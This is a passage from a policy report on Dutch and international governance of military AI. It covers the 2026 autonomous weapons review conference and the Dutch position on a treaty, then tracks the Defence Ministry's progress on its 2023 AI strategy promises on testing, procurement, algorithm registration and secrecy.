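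Reliability and traceability are also among NATO's six principles, which the Netherlands and the United States both accepted in 2021. Brekelmans had said in A Coruña that trustworthy AI must be predictable. The group that the Netherlands chaired produced a text that omits qualities the Dutch government expects of its own systems. The omission shows that these standards are far from becoming global rules, but not that the Netherlands abandoned them, because a chair cannot impose national policy on a group that works by consensus.

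### The review conference and the Dutch position on a treaty

The convention's member states met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives Stop Killer Robots' count halfway through the conference. According to Jurist, that count includes states that were only open to negotiating such an instrument. The convention also works by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented a mandate for treaty negotiations.

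On 21 November, the 128 member states gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. They will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The Netherlands was not among them, and no Dutch national statement from the conference appears to be public, so its position has to be inferred from earlier documents. In 2022 the cabinet named a protocol to the convention as one way to establish the ban, and a protocol binds the states that join it. Dutch diplomats were vaguer in the autumn 2025 session of the General Assembly's First Committee. *UNGA 1C80*, from the Dutch Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, calls for "clear and technology-agnostic measures" where existing law falls short, but does not specify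 in that passage whether they would be legally binding.

In December 2025 the Dutch government told parliament that states that develop or use these weapons should be part of any new mandate. The Netherlands thus appears to support a binding ban in principle but to prioritise the participation of the military powers. As chair, it had a reason to stay neutral until September. That reason had largely gone by November, when a clear national position would have had more influence.

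### The critics and the government's case

In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition that includes the Dutch peace organisation PAX, asked states to support a mandate for negotiating a protocol. After the conference it criticised the outcome as a diluted mandate that delays a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. Human Rights Watch called the result "disappointing", according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

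The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. It still uses the term "meaningful human control", which Dutch diplomats now tend to avoid. Its statement of 18 November, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urges states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". In September the ICRC had called the expert group's report a "missed opportunity", because states had repeated general principles when developers and users of weapons needed operational guidance. The ICRC was addressing all the states involved, but its objection about guidance also applies to Dutch policy, which doesn't define the required degree of control.

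The government's case for patience goes back to 2022. Some states and campaigners already wanted to leave the convention and write a treaty elsewhere, as others had done for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The government doubted that a treaty without the military powers would be effective, and Singapore made a similar argument in September 2026. Several European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty over threats from Russia, which gives this argument some support. But consensus lets the states with the most to lose from a ban block it. A treaty among willing states would at least bind its members, and it could give manufacturers in those countries a clear rule.

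The government also keeps this debate apart from REAIM. In the December 2025 letter, the ministers called the discussions on autonomous weapons and on wider military AI "separate and complementary", but explained only that the weapons talks are more specific. A practical argument for the division is that the expert group belongs to a convention that can produce binding protocols, and adding REAIM's wider agenda could slow talks that have already taken more than a decade.

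Because of this separation, the expert group's text does not cover systems that recommend targets. As long as a person makes the decision, such a system is not an autonomous weapon, even if that person approves nearly every recommendation without checking it. Only existing law and the REAIM and NATO commitments then apply. An armed force could easily turn such a system into an autonomous weapon by connecting the software to a weapon and removing the approval step.

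## How the Ministry of Defence applies the commitments when it buys and uses AI

The safeguards on software that only advises a commander depend largely on the ministry that buys it. In a 2026 letter, the Dutch Ministry of Defence described AI decision-support systems as the backbone of every mission. Its promises about controlling AI date from the 2023 Defence AI strategy.

### What the Defence AI strategy promised

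The strategy covers five areas of use: unmanned autonomous systems, decision support and intelligence, logistics and maintenance, business operations, and safety within the organisation. Some applications already existed on a small scale in 2023. The air force and navy had automated some of their deployment and maintenance planning. The army used automatic image recognition, as did the Marechaussee, a military police force that also guards the Dutch borders.

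The Dutch Ministry of Defence expected AI to support decisions mainly in the first three steps of the "observe, orient, decide, act" cycle, a common model of military decision-making. AI would therefore influence the decision itself as well as the information behind it. The ministry expected some applications to prescribe what users should do. It also warned that trust in data can conflict with intuition and experience, while the time available for decisions keeps shrinking.

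The ministry admitted that it was not ready for this. It had not clearly assigned responsibility for data and AI applications, and it lacked suitable technology. It promised norms that auditors could use to test algorithms, a framework for explainability and transparency, and better oversight of how staff use algorithms. It also promised a system to verify, validate and accredit AI. Verification checks whether a system meets its specifications, validation checks whether it works for its intended purpose, and accreditation is formal permission to use it.

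The strategy mentions NATO's Review Board but not NATO's six principles, although it covers many of the same points. For example, people remain responsible for setting a system's goals and limits, and the ministry must keep checking that AI in operational systems stays within those limits. Two principles get less attention. The ministry mentioned public concern about bias but promised no specific measure against bias, and the strategy has no equivalent of NATO's requirement that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system.

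The strategy also sets no dates for the individual promises. The ministry put its milestones in a separate roadmap, which it called a "living document" and did not include in the publication. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a particular promise is late, only whether the ministry has reported keeping it.

### The note of 17 May 2023

According to the *Nota Defensie Strategie Data Science en AI 2023-2027*, an internal note from the Ministry of Defence's chief information officer, the state secretary received a draft of the ministry's data science and AI strategy in October 2022, four months before the REAIM summit in The Hague. After the summit and comments from the minister, officials rearranged the text and updated its passages on legal and policy frameworks for responsible use.

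The ministers received the finished strategy together with the draft letter on the results of REAIM. The chief information officer advised them to send the strategy to parliament first. The officer wrote that the strategy overlapped with REAIM in substance but otherwise had "no relation" (in translation) to the follow-up to REAIM.

The officer was discussing the order of two letters and may have meant only that neither had to wait for the other. The strategy supports this reading, because the ministry planned to use the international network from the summit to develop new policy.

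The remark could also indicate that the ministry treated its own AI programme and the diplomacy as separate. The note describes the strategy's value in terms of military operations and mentions no task arising from the Call to Action. The administrative reading fits the remark better, but the rest of the note suggests that the summit helped officials update the strategy without changing its purpose.

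### What the ministry has reported since

| Promise in 2023 | Latest position in the ministry's letters and answers |
|---|---|
| Norms for auditing algorithms | Still strengthening internal governance of data and algorithms (June 2025) |
| Framework for explainability and transparency | No completed framework reported in June 2025, December 2025 or May 2026 |
| Better oversight of algorithms | Inventory started in late 2023 and still unfinished in June 2025 |
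| System for verification, validation and accreditation | Studying how to verify and validate military AI (May 2026) |

The delay in testing matters most because the government has asked other states to test their AI applications. In its April 2025 submission to the UN, the Kingdom of the Netherlands wrote that states must adequately assess whether AI applications work as designed and suit a specific use. The Kingdom also recommended "proven and reliable" procedures for testing and validation, and wanted personnel to train with a system before it is deployed.

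Thirteen months later, defence minister Yeşilgöz-Zegerius told parliament that her ministry was studying how to verify and validate military AI and working on a process for acquiring it responsibly. In the same answers (Jagtenberg, El Boujdaini and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, 2026, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*), she promised that the ministry would validate the output of AI models before operational use, for example in a simulation. The ministry may well test individual systems thoroughly already, but without a common method it is hard to compare results between units or to know when a test is sufficient.

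In March 2025, before its Ministry of Defence had finished its own work, the Netherlands presented other countries with a blueprint for introducing responsible AI policy in defence organisations. It did so at a conference of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The letter to parliament of 15 December 2025, filed as the Dutch government's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2025), mentions the blueprint in one sentence. The blueprint's text does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot check whether the ministry follows its own advice.

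In July 2025 State Secretary Gijs Tuinman sent parliament Defence's broader Digital Transformation Strategy, under the motto "combat power through computing power" (translated). In his covering letter (Ministerie van Defensie, *Kamerbrief Digitale Transformatie Strategie*, 2025), he wrote that Defence can and must lead internationally in AI and autonomy. He called for responsible use and attention to ethical frameworks, but did not report on the 2023 promises. He announced an implementation plan with monitoring and regular progress reports to parliament.

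Research has made more visible progress. ELSA Lab Defence, which studies the ethical, legal and societal aspects of military AI, is investigating human control and liability. The Netherlands Defence Academy's faculty of military sciences is taking part in two international projects on how the law applies to military AI in armed conflict. The ministry also wants to involve the public, and the NL AIC, a Dutch coalition of organisations working on AI, describes the ELSA labs as a place where citizens and civil society can join the discussion. This work can inform rules for project managers but does not replace them.

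### The advice from the global commission

The ministry received more detailed guidance in September 2025, when the global commission on military AI (GC REAIM) published its report. *Responsible by Design* (2025) mainly argues that developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the earliest stage, because the eventual user may be unable to correct its flaws.

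The commission advises armed forces to record a system's intended use before deployment and to update their procedures and rules of engagement accordingly. If a system produces unexpected results, they should investigate whether personnel used it correctly and reconsider whether it is suitable. Systems should alert an operator when an unexpected situation may threaten the lives of protected people, and operators need a secure way to report misuse or malfunctions. Armed forces should also plan early how they will retire a system and dispose of its data.

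The commission explains why human approval may be a weak safeguard when AI is used for decision support. People tend to accept a computer's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. An initial AI estimate of casualties can still influence judgements after better information arrives. Commanders who rely on such estimates for years may also lose the ability to judge for themselves whether civilian harm would be excessive. Testing only the software would miss these problems, so the ministry also has to test how people use it.

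The commission considers legal weapons reviews valuable but thinks they may not be enough, given the growing role of companies in military technology. It wants states to use procurement and contracts to make suppliers show early on how they reduce risks. It also wants military AI to be tested as robustly as other safety-critical systems.

Both Dutch ministries commented on the report before publication, and Brekelmans and Van Weel wrote a foreword welcoming it as guidance for states and industry. In December 2025 the Dutch government told parliament that Defence was examining how to implement the recommendations for armed forces, but did not say which ones the ministry would adopt or when.

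### The Pathways as a checklist

The Pathways to Action, which the Netherlands endorsed in February 2026, contains a shorter list of national measures. Paragraphs 13 to 21 can serve as a checklist for Dutch policy.

| Paragraph | Measure | Dutch position |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Involve personnel in development and testing, and train them before use | The 2023 strategy provides for teams that include users, and for AI in military training |
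| 14 | Consider risk assessments before deployment and update them | The strategy calls for a preventive approach to risk but sets no standard assessment |
| 15 | Include testing in policy and procurement, and link systems to defined uses | Acquisition process and testing methods still in development in May 2026 |
| 16 | Conduct legal reviews of weapons, means and methods of warfare | An existing committee advises the minister |
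| 17 | Protect data against theft and manipulation | The strategy promises security by design |
| 18 | Keep audit trails and report incidents | The strategy promises documentation and a process for reporting faults |
| 19 | Adapt doctrine and procedures to ensure accountability | The strategy promises new doctrine |
| 20 | Set out clear chains of command and responsibility | The strategy promises to assign ownership of data and algorithms |
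| 21 | Appoint a focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer | The strategy provides for chief data officers, with no separate post for responsible AI |

The ministry had planned most of these measures more than two and a half years before the summit in A Coruña. The Netherlands can endorse the list without changing its policy, partly because the REAIM text is cautiously worded. States should "encourage" the appointment of a focal point and "consider" risk assessments, so a ministry could consider an assessment, decide against it and still follow the text.

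The legal review is the most firmly established item, but it is debatable whether decision-support software counts as a weapon or as a means or method of warfare. If it does not, the review may not cover the kind of AI that the ministry expects to use in every mission. A standard risk assessment would help. The government already has a civilian model, the human rights impact assessment for algorithms, which the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Kabinetsreactie AIV-advies op AI (kunstmatige intelligentie) in het buitenland beleid* (2025) lists among Dutch policy instruments.

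The chief information officer, who advised on both the AI strategy and the register of algorithms, is the closest match to the focal point described in paragraph 21. But that officer also has to help the armed forces adopt AI, so a separate official for responsible use would be better placed to object when a project is moving too fast.

### Buying faster

The ministry is speeding up its purchases while it works on responsible acquisition. Its *Defence Strategy for Industry and Innovation 2025–2029* provides for "more and quicker use of exception provisions" in procurement. Buyers now also consider where a product comes from and how soon a supplier can deliver it. In a December 2025 letter, the ministry reported good results with an exception under defence procurement law, which it had used for items such as personal equipment (Ministerie van Defensie, 2025).

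The ministry gives the Leopard 2A8 tank as an example of a faster purchase. It wrote to parliament about the tanks in October 2024 and signed the contract in May 2025. The ministry also mentions buying products off the shelf and raising the thresholds in the Defence Materiel Process, the procedure for preparing large purchases and reporting on them to parliament. Parliament can follow a tank purchase because it is a large project, but AI software often costs far less, so higher thresholds could leave more of it outside this procedure.

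The ministry can buy AI quickly and still use it responsibly. The industry strategy calls for earlier tests in an operational setting, which would let soldiers find faults before the ministry buys a system in large numbers. Responsible use is more at risk when the ministry buys off the shelf, because the supplier has already chosen the training data and run its own tests, and the ministry can examine that work only if the supplier shares it.

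The 2023 strategy requires contracts with suppliers to let the ministry export its data, so that it does not become dependent on one company. This condition makes it easier to change supplier but gives the ministry little information about how a model was built. The global commission's proposal would go further by requiring suppliers to show how they have dealt with risks.

The ministry also builds its own systems. Defense Mirror's *Netherlands to Spend $352M on Drones, AI in 2025* describes DefGPT, an in-house tool modelled on ChatGPT and isolated from the public internet. Isolation helps to protect sensitive data, as paragraph 17 of the Pathways recommends, but it does not prevent wrong answers, which users would still have to recognise. Tuinman also asked AI companies for solutions they could deliver within six months. That leaves little time to develop a testing method for each new product,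 so a standard method is more urgent.

### The Land Information Manoeuvre Centre

The army has previously started using data in a new way before the rules were clear. In 2020, during the coronavirus pandemic, it set up the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre as an experiment to collect and analyse information about developments in society. The defence minister halted the centre's work that November, after the newspaper NRC reported that it was gathering information about people in the Netherlands.

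A commission led by Harm Brouwer investigated the centre and concluded that it had lacked a legal basis. Parliament received the commission's report, *Grondslag gezocht* ("Legal basis sought"), on 13 January 2023. According to the chief information officer's note of May 2023, the commission stressed compliance with the law and called for additional legal and ethical frameworks for experiments with information-led operations. In these operations, armed forces try to use information faster and better than their opponents. The ministry considers AI a key technology for such operations.

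The centre's work shows that a general promise to obey the law is not enough if nobody checks a project's legal basis before it starts. The work predates the NATO principles and REAIM, so it is not evidence of whether the ministry follows either. In the same note, the ministry explained that the updated passages on legal frameworks brought its AI strategy closer to the Brouwer report. The strategy's promises on compliance are therefore partly a response to a domestic failure, as well as to the summit.

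### The algorithm register

The register of algorithms is a more recent test of the commitments. It is a public website where Dutch government bodies describe the algorithms they use. The highest priority is to register high-risk AI, as defined in the EU's AI Act. The second is to register "impactful" algorithms, which have direct legal consequences for people or affect how the government classifies them. Other algorithms form a third category.

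In June 2025 Defence had two entries in the algorithm register, both in the third category: a dashboard that shows how ready the armed forces are for deployment, and software that removes personal details from documents. In the Ministerie van Defensie's *Planning en Voortgang Algoritmeregister* (2025), Tuinman told parliament that the ministry knew of no high-risk AI in its organisation. He said most units had finished looking for it, but the search for impactful algorithms would continue until the end of 2025.

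According to an internal Ministry of Defence note of 16 June 2025, the units' original deadline was the third quarter of 2025, but they needed more time. The government's annual report of May 2025 nevertheless stated that Defence did not (yet) have any high-risk or impactful algorithms that it needed to register. Defence had found no such impactful algorithms, but its search was unfinished. Tuinman was more careful in his letter, and he promised to report again in the annual report for 2025.

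He also said openly that Defence had to prepare the armed forces for a possible conflict, and that he considered this more important than filling the register. This is a defensible reason to give publication a lower priority, since it takes staff time and has little military value. It is a weaker reason to delay the inventory, because the ministry cannot audit algorithms if it does not know that its units use them.

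### The EU exemption and the case for secrecy

The AI Act does not apply to systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Ministry therefore does not have to follow the Act's rules on high-risk AI for a targeting system or publish its military algorithms in the Dutch register. Other laws still apply, including humanitarian law and the legislation on the intelligence services. But without the Act's detailed duties on testing, documentation and human oversight, the voluntary commitments to NATO and REAIM are more important.

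The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. The Marechaussee belongs to the armed forces but also does police and border work, and the Act classifies several uses of AI in those fields as high-risk. A system for checking travellers is not military just because a Defence organisation operates it. The ministry therefore has to consider what each system does when it compiles its inventory, not only which unit owns it.

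Tuinman defends secrecy by arguing that descriptions of algorithms can reveal what the armed forces can do. An opponent who knows how a system recognises vehicles could learn to deceive it. Even algorithms without a direct military use can reveal technical capabilities, so the ministry publishes only general descriptions. These are good reasons to withhold training data, test results and operational limits.

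They are less convincing as reasons to withhold the rules themselves. The British defence ministry published a directive on dependable AI in 2024, and GC REAIM recommends it as an explanation of how armed forces can audit AI systems. The Dutch ministry could also publish its audit norms, its acquisition process and the blueprint it presented in March 2025 without revealing what any particular system can do.
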